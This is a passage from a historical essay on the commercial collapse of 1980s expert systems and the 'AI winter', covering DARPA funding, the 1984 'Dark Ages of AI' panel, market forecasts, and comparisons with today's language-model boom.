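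Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, led to impressive prototypes, and reached the market in the 1980s through start-ups with close ties to universities. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. The comparison is the best available test of explanations that blame academic founders or venture capital, because database companies had both. Haigh argues that expert systems did worse because most companies could not develop the skills to use the software well.

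Participants in the 2018 meeting suggested other differences. Denny Brown of Teknowledge noted that databases had a common query language, SQL, while expert-system tools had nothing like it. Brian McCune, whose company built systems for the military, replied that standards come after success. He thought the important difference was that database companies were replacing systems that every large company already had. McCune's argument seems stronger. A database salesman could offer a better way to do something the customer was already paying for, while the seller of a shell first had to find a suitable problem, then a willing specialist and somebody to write the rules.

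### DARPA's retreat

Within Strategic Computing, speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh, drawing on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, writes that budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part, and that the agency's leaders quietly moved computing research toward high-performance machines for numerical work.

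DARPA did not abandon AI altogether. McCune remembered a 1989 discussion about whether to end military AI funding entirely. Someone argued that a single logistics application had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. The savings figure is secondhand and cannot be checked from his account.

DARPA's retreat hurt the suppliers, which had relied partly on its money, more than their failure influenced DARPA. Haigh does not list their failure among the reasons for the retreat. But the cuts cannot explain every failure. LMI had been losing money for years and went bankrupt months before DARPA gave up on the vehicle. Annual revenue at Applied Expert Systems, which sold financial-planning software, fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day when a change in tax law drove its main client, Travelers Insurance, out of the tax-shelter business.

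The commercial failures did more damage to private investment. Phillips reports that most financiers avoided companies described as "artificial intelligence" in the early 1990s. Some companies still funded AI research. Lenat's Cyc project, which tried to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts and rules, ran for ten years at MCC, a research consortium funded largely by its member companies. Haigh writes that Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million in funding. Lenat put its funding in those years at $40–50 million and remembered 450 people in the whole consortium, so Haigh's numbers probably describe MCC rather than Cyc.

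### How wide the winter was, and whether it was the first

Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump, citing book mentions and Turing Awards as well as the loss of companies and military funding. In Google's collection of English books, the phrase "expert systems" peaked in the late 1980s, when it was as common as "artificial intelligence." Use of both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as it had at its peak. No Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, went to work in AI from 1995 to 2010.

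Neither counts of the words "artificial intelligence" nor Turing Awards measure research money or activity. Researchers on neural networks kept working through these years under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so the word counts miss them, and Turing Awards often come decades after the work. AI even became more prominent in teaching. In 1991, during the commercial collapse, the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. The evidence for a winter is therefore strong for the industry and for DARPA's ambitions, but much weaker for universities.

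Most histories call the slump of the late 1980s the second AI winter and place the first in the 1970s. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the earlier winter never happened and that the late-1980s slump was the first real one. AI had prominent critics in the 1970s, but its research community grew steadily, mentions of it in books increased, and at least seven textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977.

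AI funding fell in at least some places in the 1970s, which is evidence against him. Sir James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British government led to cuts from which, according to Phillips, British AI took ten years to recover. She also says DARPA's support for AI had declined by the late 1970s. But there was almost no AI industry to collapse then; Phillips names AICorp, founded in 1975, as the first AI company. If a winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and commercial interest, the one that began in the late 1980s was the first.

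The downturn may also have been mainly American and British. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications both rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he warns that histories in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. The timing also seems to have differed in continental Europe. In December 1990, Harmon's newsletter still predicted a shakeout among Europe's smaller vendors like the one the United States had already been through.

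## How the episode has been used in arguments about AI hype and forecasts, 1984–2026

At the main American AI conference in 1984, a journalist, a DARPA official and several researchers discussed whether people expected too much of the field. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and John McDermott, who wrote XCON, was a panelist.

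### The worst case of 1984

Drew McDermott opened with a worst case, set five years ahead, that he said some people were calling an "AI Winter". In it, self-driving vehicles would fail and bring down DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. This part of the scenario largely came true. DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987, and *AI winter*, an archived web article, says the programme stopped new spending on AI in 1988, though DARPA kept funding some AI work. In McDermott's scenario, the Fifth Generation project would also come to nothing, and the Japanese government would immediately get out of computing. The project's original goals did fade away in the 1990s, but the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, with figures up to 1994, found Japan's government and companies working together on AI and gaining on the United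 States.

The scenario was too gloomy about business. In it, every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other big companies lose interest. But the four best-known tool companies lasted into the late 1990s in some form. According to Gill, major companies did reduce or end their commitment to expert systems, but the Commerce Department estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies still used AI to some degree in about 1993.

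The final prediction was that nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and that researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Many private financiers did stay away, but total American spending on AI research held steady at just over $200 million a year from 1990, by the Commerce Department's count. The prediction about names was more accurate. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalled being advised in 1990, on finishing a PhD, to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

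After describing this scenario, Drew McDermott said he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". A milder version is roughly what happened, so he had described the coming downturn in detail but misjudged its likelihood. Later writers tend to mention only the scenario. Mitchell quotes it at length as a warning and leaves out the sentence about its likelihood. *AI winter* credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, though Minsky was not on the panel. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post, remarks that much of the transcript could have come from 35 years later.

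Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He said that Xerox, Exxon and other large companies were setting up AI groups without enough trained people to fill them, and that many members had done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department, after which research would lose its funding. There is some support for his claim about training. White (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, surveyed 40 users and found that their "knowledge engineers" were almost always programmers, although this doesn't show that their systems failed for lack of training. There is little sign that complaints from company presidents led to lost funding, since DARPA had its own reasons to retreat. Schank also thought that start-ups founded by AI researchers were less of a danger because they had been forced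 to learn how to build a product, but several of them were soon losing millions.

John McDermott doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. Even if customers had false ideas about which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often a finished system would make mistakes, he expected them to become better informed and carry on, provided some systems were truly helpful. Someone in the audience asked for successful systems from the past five years other than XCON, and said he couldn't see any. McDermott named several but did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved. The steady research budget of the early 1990s suggests he was partly right about funders, but commercial customers were less patient.

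Ron Ohlander, the DARPA official, predicted many failures and a shakeout among both the machine makers and the expert-systems companies, with enough successes to keep interest alive. This was the session's most accurate forecast for the industry. He also expected government funding to hold up or grow, but he was wrong about Strategic Computing. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank without bursting. This describes what happened to university research fairly well, but it is a poor description of what happened to Symbolics.

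### Forecasts of the market

INPUT's market-research report *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) forecast that yearly spending on AI software and services would rise from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. The forecast excluded robotics, vision systems and most specialized hardware. Within that total, spending on expert-system tools and AI programming languages was to rise from $20 million to $230 million. Paul Harmon's optimistic projection of American tool sales in 1990 was less than half of the $230 million. He did not count languages, but Lisp sales were far too small to make up the difference. If Ovum's figures, which were about twice Harmon's, were more accurate, INPUT's forecast for tools was fairly close.

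INPUT's forecast for the whole market was less accurate. It had predicted purchases of around $900 million in 1990. The Commerce Department put the world market for AI at about that much in 1993, but about two thirds of it was work that companies and governments did for themselves. AI vendors in North America took in slightly over $200 million.

Gill cites a much higher prediction of $4 billion and says the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller. That would make it roughly $400 million, in line with the Commerce Department's figure of $350 million for expert systems in North America in 1993, including in-house work. The forecasts differed from one another almost as much as from the outcome, no doubt partly because they covered different things.

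The same problem affects descriptions of the peak. Russell and Norvig write in a standard textbook, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, that the industry reached "billions of dollars" in 1988, but that figure includes robots, vision systems and hardware. Compared with vendors' software revenue in 1993, it appears to show a spectacular crash, but most of the drop comes from the change of definition.

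INPUT had foreseen much of the trouble. A tool could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation that only one person could use, and customers wanted software for the computers they already owned. Maintenance was also a serious concern. Its cost could cancel out the benefit of some applications, and INPUT cited DEC's training programme and maintenance group as a sign of how high that cost might be. INPUT still forecast growth of 50% a year, apparently assuming that vendors would follow its advice.

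Large users were optimistic too. Time reported that Du Pont expected its number of systems to grow tenfold, to 2,000, by 1990, and that IBM expected its number to double every year for the next few years. Harmon estimated that there were several hundred larger applications and several thousand smaller ones altogether in January 1990, so it seems unlikely that Du Pont alone had 2,000.

Harmon offers the best test of a forecaster because he published numbers every January and went back to them a year later. In his newsletter for Cutter Information Corp., he compared the unit sales he had projected for 1989 with what he now thought vendors had sold:

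| Type of tool | Projected for 1989 | Estimated for 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 |

Harmon had also projected sales of 70,000 small tools. VP-Expert, which made up the great majority of that category, sold about 30,000 copies that year. The smallest miss in the table is for Lisp-based tools, which he had said would nearly disappear along with the Lisp machine vendors. He marked that prediction correct anyway. He scored himself eight right, one mostly right and two wrong, but admitted that the predictions had been rather general and conservative.

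Encouraged by this, he made a bolder claim in January 1990, writing that "the AI winter is over." He said the weaker vendors were gone or failing, and predicted that Aion would pass $30 million in sales by the end of the year and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better.

Some evidence already pointed the other way. White, presenting INPUT's survey in October 1989, reported that only 43% of users' applications were in production. More than half of those ran on PCs, and he found few on mainframes. His slide on users' future plans contained one word, "uncertain". The sample was small and mostly from finance. Harmon had a sensible explanation for slow mainframe sales: companies were buying the PC version first, to learn on, and would buy the mainframe version when they had something to run.

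The vendors that the Commerce Department surveyed made a profit as a group in only one of the years from 1989 to 1992, and the department attributed much of their loss to the collapse of the mainframe business. Four large public vendors whose accounts it also examined lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993.

Even so, the department found that AI vendors' sales more than doubled from 1988 to 1993. Some of the increase came from neural networks and other products, but expert-system vendors also sold about $150 million in North America in 1993, roughly twice Harmon's American figure for 1988. These figures count different things, so they do not rule out a dip between those years. But they suggest that the early 1990s were bad mainly because sellers could not make money, and less because customers stopped buying.

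This makes Ovum's forecast look better than Harmon's. Ovum's analysts, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), acknowledged in *Expert systems—the second wave* that the business had just been through a terrible period. They expected a second wave of more modest applications, integrated with ordinary data processing. Nineteen of the 29 leading banks they contacted had a system in operation, and at least seven of the 12 they studied closely had started using theirs within the past year. Their forecast of growth above 30% a year well into the 1990s was probably too high, since sales can double in five years at 15% a year. But they were right about the direction, and warned that many vendors were financially weak.

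### Lessons that later writers have drawn

Mitchell treats the collapse as part of a repeating cycle. An apparent breakthrough leads to confident predictions and heavy investment, then progress stalls and the money goes away. Mitchell attributes this cycle to people's poor understanding of intelligence. For example, they take success on a narrow task for a first step toward general intelligence, or assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. Expert systems were brittle because specialists rely on common sense without noticing it, and so never put it into the rules.

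That explains Mycin's advice on cholera well, but it explains the commercial losses less well. Gill attributed most of the abandonments to management problems, and DEC could want its orders checked without believing anything about general intelligence.

In 2008, James Hendler attributed the collapse to three causes that coincided, according to Wilson's summary in *NLP Meets the World* (2025). The US government cut AI funding in the 1970s, with effects that took five to ten years to appear. AI researchers disowned expert systems even though industry was using them successfully. And the hardware for running AI programs became far cheaper, which disrupted existing arrangements. The fall in hardware prices clearly applies to the Lisp machine makers. The funding explanation fits the dates poorly, since DARPA was spending more on AI in 1983 and the cuts that hurt suppliers came at the end of the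 decade. But a combination of causes is more plausible than a single one, because LMI, Teknowledge and Syntelligence failed in such different ways.

Wilson therefore advises researchers who talk to journalists to keep expectations realistic and to remind people of older successes that no longer seem remarkable, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books. Wilson concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion. Drew McDermott had asked for much the same in 1984, and Ohlander had replied that he wasn't sure a lot could be done. More modest claims might have prevented XCON's near-cancellations, but they would not have helped Symbolics compete with cheaper workstations.

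### Sales forecasts and human-level AI

People often cite the 1980s as a reason to distrust predictions of human-level AI. Muehlhauser, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, most researchers had learned to be careful. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs that could make money.

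The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it might match the brain and had little to do with expert systems. The collection is small and not very diverse, and Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, so many researchers may have held opinions that nobody recorded.

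Still, his main point seems right. INPUT and Harmon were predicting what companies would buy, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about that but right about what machines will be able to do. Their misses are a reason to discount analysts' sales projections during a boom, but they provide very little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

The record of past predictions gives better grounds for doubting such dates. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. But forecasts are not always too optimistic. Levermore (2023) checked experts' forecasts from 2016 and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

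### Comparisons with the present boom

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares expert systems with large language models, which now dominate AI, and describes three ways for a boom to end. In the first, disillusionment, hopes fail and the money leaves, as happened with expert systems. In the second, realism, the bubble deflates slowly until people use the technology where it works. In the third, "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds the hopes, as the internet eventually did. Senator writes as though the current enthusiasm will fade, but does not rule out an explosion.

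Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, uses steam power as the precedent instead. Steam transformed one industry after another for two centuries and then, around 1900, stopped being the best answer to new problems, though steam turbines still generate electricity. Brooks grants that machine learning is having "tremendous success after success" and says nobody knows when the successes might run out. His argument supports working on successors now, but it does not imply that investors are about to lose their money.

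On the other side, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, point out that past inflated expectations prove nothing about the future. They were discussing software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, which had disappointed companies in the 1990s. Neural networks also had several rounds of hype before their breakthrough in the 2010s, so a failed boom can be a poor guide to the future of even the same technology.

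The precedent is better used to ask which causes of the earlier failures are still present. The upkeep of hand-written rules, probably the main reason companies abandoned working systems, is mostly gone. Software Memories adds that expert systems could not benefit from data and that their builders assumed the rules they needed already existed in specialists' heads. A language model learns from data, without interviews with specialists, and its developer can update it once for all customers. Companies still have to keep their own documents and instructions current. DEC's engineers, however, could find a bad rule and rewrite it, whereas Senator notes that people can barely examine knowledge spread across a vast number of learned weights.

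Mitchell argued in 2021 that learned systems are also brittle, since they can pick up accidental patterns in their training data that fail on new cases. A language model covers a far wider range of cases than Mycin did, but its wrong answers can look as convincing as its right ones.

Today's makers of specialized AI hardware are in a stronger position than Symbolics was. AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world, chiefly Nvidia, and Senator observes that the chips are part of the wider computing infrastructure. These companies are probably threatened less by a cheap general-purpose rival than by a fall in orders.

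The sums are also much larger. Senator cites corporate investment in AI of more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with typical estimates of around $1 billion a year in 1985. But investment reflects investors' hopes, and a larger boom can be followed by a larger collapse. Senator also reports that 78% of organizations use AI for at least one function. Widespread use does not rule out another winter, since the Commerce Department's figure was 70–80% of the Fortune 500 in about 1993. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and a company counts as a user whether it has one small program or depends on AI every day. Data on how much customers pay and whether they renew would be more useful. Senator also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, but pilots are trials, so this figure is not comparable with the share of finished systems that companies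 later dropped in Gill's study.

American AI research still depends on a few funders, but the main ones have changed. From 1989 to 1994 the federal government paid for 75% of it, and more than 80% of that money came from the Defense Department, or about 60% of the total. Large companies now pay for much of the work, and researchers have left universities for the funding and equipment those companies offer. A change of priorities at one agency would do less harm than it did in 1987, but a handful of companies could still all cut back at once, for instance if their shareholders lost patience.

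Such a cut would not necessarily stop AI from improving. Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that work on specific tasks continued during past winters. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found that research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make the web's contents readable by programs, boomed in the 2000s. Most illustrated histories of AI show that decade as a winter.

This precedent may be too comforting, however. In the 1990s researchers could make a lot of progress with modest budgets and ordinary computers. The largest models need enormous amounts of equipment, so a sharp fall in investment would probably slow progress more now than it did then. But it would not undo the progress already made, because a trained model will keep working for anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it, even as its knowledge ages. An expert system, by contrast, became useless soon after the people who understood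 its rules left.
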